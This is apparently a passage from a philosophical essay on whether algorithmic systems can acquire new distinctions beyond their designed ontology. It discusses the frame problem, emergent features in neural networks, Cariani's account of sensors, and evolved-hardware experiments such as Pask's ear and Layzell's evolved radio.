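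Suppose there are ten steps, each with 20 possible moves. If the robot can recognise only the final success, it may have to try 20^10 sequences, or about ten trillion. If each correct step gave some sign, 200 tries would be enough. This difficulty concerns resources, and it would be just as great for an animal that searched in the same way. Roli and colleagues hold that Caledonian crows solve puzzles with several steps through insight, and that insight is not algorithmic. They don't explain how insight finds the right sequence so quickly. One ordinary explanation is that crows already know a good deal about sticks and holes, which a robot could learn too.

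Roli and colleagues also claim that an AI agent's inputs entirely determine its outputs, so none of its actions arise from the history of its own organisation. A commenter in *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, a LessWrong discussion, seems right to reply that a language model has plenty of such history in its weights and context window.

### Relevance and the frame problem

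John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes identified a related difficulty in 1969, when they tried to describe actions in formal logic. A man who looks up a number in a telephone book still has his telephone afterwards, but a program can't deduce this unless some rule implies it. With 100 possible actions and 1,000 facts, a programmer might need up to 100,000 statements about what does not change. McCarthy and Hayes called this the frame problem. Logicians later found compact ways to state that facts persist unless something changes them, which largely solved the problem in its original form.

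Philosophers use the name "frame problem" for the broader question of how a system can find the few facts that matter without first checking all the others. In a 1984 essay, Daniel Dennett imagined a robot that has to rescue its battery from a room with a bomb in it. The bomb goes off while the robot is still working out that removing the battery won't change the colour of the walls. Its designers then build another robot to separate relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but it sits outside the room listing thousands of consequences to ignore.

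Jaeger and colleagues argue that no algorithm can fully solve this broader problem. A system searching for a solution needs limits on where to look. Finding good limits takes another search, which needs its own limits, and so on without end. They add that relevant features share no property that a general rule could pick out. Heuristics, or rules of thumb, save time, but a system has to recognise what kind of situation it is in before it can choose the right one.

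The regress shows that a system can't derive all its judgements of relevance from earlier judgements, so it needs a starting point, as organisms do. Jaeger's example of a creature that copes with the problem is a bacterium, which has evolved mechanisms for telling nutrients from toxins. *E. coli* has about five types of receptor for this purpose. An individual bacterium inherits receptors that respond to sugar, so it doesn't have to work out that sugar matters. If an inherited starting point is enough to stop the regress, one that comes from programming or training should be enough too.

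In one existing computational account of relevance, which Jaeger and colleagues discuss, a system constantly compares its predictions with its sensory input and concentrates on the signals where its errors are falling fastest. They object that such accounts assume the system's goals without explaining where they come from. They think a thing is relevant to an organism because it helps or threatens a being that has to keep itself alive. This is the constitutive claim about self-production again, and it does not rule out a program that picks out what is relevant to a goal somebody else gave it.

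### What two symbols can express

A computer has only two symbols, 0 and 1, and no program can add a third, but a program can distinguish many patterns of 0s and 1s. For example, a machine on a ship with a single light sensor can record 1 for every second of light and 0 for every second of darkness, and then identify lighthouses by their rhythm, as sailors do. This is a problem for versions of the argument that infer fixed concepts from fixed symbols.

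| Ten seconds of readings | What they indicate | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1000010000 | A lighthouse that flashes every five seconds | 00 |
| 1010000000 | A lighthouse with two flashes every ten seconds | 01 |
| 1111100000 | A lighthouse with five seconds of light, then five of darkness | 10 |
| 1010100000 | A lighthouse built after the programmer died | 11 |

A program that looks for recurring patterns can add the last row by itself, and it can use three-digit labels when the two-digit ones run out. Ten seconds of readings have 1,024 possible patterns, and the number of ways to divide these into two groups has 309 digits. Longer recordings allow more categories, limited only by the machine's memory. The designer fixed the two symbols and the sensor, but the categories depend on what the ship passes.

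### Features that networks form without being told to

Trained neural networks form categories of this kind, often ones that nobody specified for them. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Li and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next move in games of Othello. They gave it only lists of moves, each given as the name of a square, without the board or the rules. The researchers could still read from its activations, with few errors, which squares were empty and which held a black or a white piece. When they altered the activations to represent a different board position, the model's predictions changed to moves that were legal in that position.

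Nanda and colleagues then found that the model represented the squares more simply, by distinguishing the current player's pieces from the opponent's. The first researchers had looked for black and white pieces.

More recently, Gurnee and colleagues found something similar in a commercial language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), they studied how the model predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens, which don't include a count of their letters, but its activations represented the number of characters since the last line break. The model compared that number with the width of earlier lines.

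People invented boards and line breaks, so networks that represent them may only be recovering human categories. The chess program AlphaZero is a better test because it learned entirely by playing against itself. Schut and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap*, searched AlphaZero for concepts that were absent from human games, then showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated them. After studying these examples, the grandmasters did better on further positions of the same type. Four players is a small sample, but the result suggests that the program had formed useful distinctions that were new to experts.

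Roli and colleagues anticipated such evidence. They concede that nobody explicitly defines the ontology of a deep-learning system, but hold that the training set-up still defines it implicitly, because people choose the variables in the data and the function that measures success. People did make those choices for all these networks. AlphaZero's concepts became part of the program because they helped it win, and nothing in its training could have led it to evaluate whether winning was worthwhile. So the evidence refutes the claim that designers must specify a system's concepts, but leaves open whether a system could detect that its data or its objective misses something important. AlphaZero, for example, would keep calculating moves if the building caught fire, because its input describes only the game.

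### When a new distinction needs a new sensor

Cariani (1998) makes a narrower claim that is easier to defend. He accepts that computation can combine a system's existing distinctions in endless ways, but holds that it can't add a distinction the sensors don't make. If a designer leaves out the necessary information, he writes, "no amount of computation on the provided features can correct the problem".

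Suppose the ship approaches a harbour with a red light on one side of the entrance and a green light on the other, both flashing in the same rhythm. The sensor responds equally to both colours, so the readings are identical, and no program that has only those readings can tell the lights apart. In general,

I(world; output) ≤ I(world; readings)

where I is again mutual information. If the program has no other source of information about the world, nothing it calculates can tell it more about the world than its readings do. In the harbour, the right-hand side is zero for the question of colour.

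This mathematical limit holds regardless of computing power, but it also applies to brains. A colour-blind sailor with the same problem can't solve it by thinking harder. In Cariani's own, less strict illustration, no straight line separates a group of As from a group of Bs when they are plotted by two features, but adding a third feature makes a clean division possible. A program that could draw a curved boundary might separate them using the original two. A new sensor is strictly necessary only when different things produce the same readings.

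Bird, Layzell and colleagues, in *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (2003), explain Cariani's view by comparing a robot's basic sensor readings and movements to an alphabet. A learning robot can form new words, but only a device that changes its own physical structure can add letters. These letters are kinds of contact with the world, unlike the 0s and 1s that encode them. The Khepera, a small research robot, has eight infrared sensors and eight light sensors, each with 1,024 possible values. Together they have 2^160 possible readings, but none would normally reveal whether a puddle is acidic.

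Cariani describes four ways to gain new distinctions:

- Put something between an existing sensor and the world. A Geiger counter turns radiation into clicks that people can hear, and a piece of red glass in front of the ship's sensor would block the green light.
- Act on the world and observe the result, as a child does by poking things. One Khepera tried to lift objects with a gripper and learned to tell from their size which were too heavy.
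- Build a new sensor. The immune system does this when it produces new antibodies and makes more of those that bind well to an invader.
- Bring a detailed physical copy of the surroundings inside, and form new detectors for it there. Cariani thinks groups of nerve cells may do this when people learn to perceive something new.

Engineers seldom let robots develop their own sensors. *Metasensor* (2024) observes that even when researchers let a robot's body and control program evolve together, its sensors usually come from a library chosen by the designer.

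### Pask's ear

In 1958, the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask demonstrated a device that grew its own sensors. According to Bird and colleagues, he made it by placing small platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and passing a limited current through them.

Threads of metallic iron grow between the electrodes where the most current flows. A thread conducts better than the acid around it, so it carries more current, while a thread that carries none dissolves. Because the total current is limited, the threads compete for it. Pask connected some of the electrodes to an output, and when the device did what he wanted, he rewarded it with more current, which let the threads grow further. He did not specify what the threads should look like.

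The growth of the threads also responds to vibration, temperature, magnetism and the chemistry of the liquid, and any of these can affect the output. In about half a day, Pask trained a device to distinguish a 50 hertz tone from a 100 hertz tone. He also trained one to detect magnetism and another differences in acidity.

Cariani wrote that the device had solved its own frame problem, though "in an extremely limited way", because it found which physical properties were relevant to its task. But Pask chose the task, and the threads became sensitive to sound because he supplied more current when they distinguished the tones, much as a neural network forms a feature because that feature reduces the loss.

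### A circuit that used more than its digital design

Thompson (1996), *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used an evolutionary algorithm running on a computer to design circuits for a field-programmable gate array, an ordinary digital chip. The circuits occupied a 10-by-10 corner of the chip's cells. An evolutionary algorithm tests a population of designs, keeps the better ones, and combines and randomly alters them to make the next generation. Thompson measured how well each design worked on the physical chip rather than in simulation.

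The task was to distinguish a square wave of 1,000 hertz from one of 10,000 hertz. This is hard without a clock, because the cells switch within billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower wave lasts a thousandth of a second. Engineers would normally add a clock or external components to measure such a long interval. Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021) reports that after thousands of generations, the algorithm produced a circuit that told the waves apart without a clock or external components.

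Some cells had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson held them at a constant value. Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, attribute the timing to a subtle analogue property of the chip, possibly stray capacitance, which is the small charge that neighbouring parts store between them. The chip's digital design treats each cell as a logic gate and ignores such effects.

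Thompson had left open how the circuit should keep time and whether its cells should behave digitally. Thompson, Harvey and Husbands (1995) had explained in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences* that artificial evolution can drop many of the simplifying rules that human designers need. But Thompson had wired the two tones to the circuit's input, so evolution produced an unexpected way to tell apart signals the circuit already received, rather than a new sense.

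### The evolved radio

Layzell's experiment did produce a new sense, although nobody wanted one. He was trying to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, with a frequency of 25,000 hertz. The circuits could use ten transistors, which about 1,500 programmable switches could connect in any combination, but no capacitors, the usual components for timing. A transistor circuit rarely oscillates by chance, so he also gave credit for a strong output, even if it was only noise. For frequencies above 60 hertz, the score was

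a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here a is the average strength of the output, f its average frequency, f_min and f_max the lowest and highest of 20 frequency measurements, f_target the frequency Layzell wanted, and k a constant. The score rises as the signal gets stronger, steadier and closer to the target frequency. It does not depend on where the signal comes from.

Ten of the 20 runs produced proper oscillators within 1 per cent of the target. Some of the others produced circuits that scored well but did not oscillate stably. These circuits seem to have been amplifying radio waves from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. The waves were steady enough during the two milliseconds of measurement to earn a good score. The copper tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial. In many of these circuits, the output voltage also rose when someone put a hand nearby.

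Other circuits in these experiments also depended on their surroundings in unplanned ways. Some oscillators stopped when a person unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Earlier circuits had worked only while connected to an oscilloscope, which they used as a path to earth. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones could change an oscillator's frequency by as much as 30 per cent. Simulations of the circuits failed to oscillate, even though they included all the stray capacitance the researchers expected.

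Bird and Layzell conclude that evolving a new sensor in simulation is practically impossible, because a programmer has to state beforehand how each stimulus affects each component. A simulation of Layzell's circuit would have included radio waves only if a programmer had thought to add them.

| Device | What people fixed | What they left open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pask's ear | The electrodes, the liquid and the behaviour that earned more current | The structure of the threads and the physical effects they responded to |
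| Thompson's circuit | The chip, the two input tones and the score | How the circuit kept time, and whether its cells behaved as logic gates |
| The evolved radio | The transistors, the switches and the score | The role of each part, and the source of the signal |

### Agents that obtain their own instruments

In Layzell's experiment, a physical circuit picked up the radio waves, but an ordinary computer ran the evolutionary algorithm that found the circuit. A digital system can therefore help produce a new sensor if it controls something physical whose properties nobody has fully specified.

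A program can infer what other programs on the same processor are doing by measuring small differences in how long its own memory accesses take. The operating system is supposed to hide this information, and no variable in any program's specification represents it. Security researchers have used this method to recover secret encryption keys. The method is hard to reconcile with Jaeger's claim that an algorithm can never get beyond its "digital ontology", because the timing depends on physical hardware that the program's formal description leaves out.

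A more capable agent could acquire an instrument. Suppose somebody asks a language-model agent to keep the fish in a tank healthy and gives it a camera, a budget and access to online shops. The fish keep dying, and nothing in the pictures explains why. The agent orders an acidity probe, asks a person or a robot to put it in the water, and writes a program to read it. The agent can now distinguish states of the water that look the same in the pictures.

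Some of this already happens in laboratories. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko et al., 2023) describes a GPT-4 system that planned experiments, wrote code to control laboratory equipment and identified coloured liquids from measurements of the light they absorbed. However, people had chosen and installed the instruments.

Cariani's account seems to allow an agent to escape the limit in this way. He writes that once a device can use external tools, the limits of active measurement are the same as those of science and technology. The limit he describes therefore applies to systems with fixed sensors and effectors, digital or not. The fish-tank agent also has some of what he calls epistemic autonomy, because it chose what kind of information to collect.

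Following the reasoning of *Metasensor*, someone could object that the agent only chose from a larger library, because engineers had invented the probe and put it in a catalogue. But most biologists also buy instruments that other people invented, and an agent that could run an experiment like Layzell's would not be restricted to a catalogue.

Jaeger could answer that an organism makes its sense organs from within, while the agent's probe and its connecting software come from outside. That is true, but it concerns whether the system produces itself rather than which distinctions it can make. He could also say that the fish matter only to the person who gave the agent its task. This too is a constitutive claim, and it does not count against the agent's functional agency.

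Roli and colleagues have a reply that is more directly about relevance. The agent ordered an acidity probe because its training text mentioned that acidity can harm fish, so the relevant variable was already implicit in its ontology. A cause of death that no text describes would be a harder case. For such cases, Cariani suggests searching for new features whenever a system can't reach the desired performance with the ones it has. An agent could do this by trying one instrument after another, but it might run out of money before it found the right one. Neither the agent nor a biologist looking at the same readings could be sure that a measurement was missing, because deaths from an undetected cause may look exactly like random deaths.
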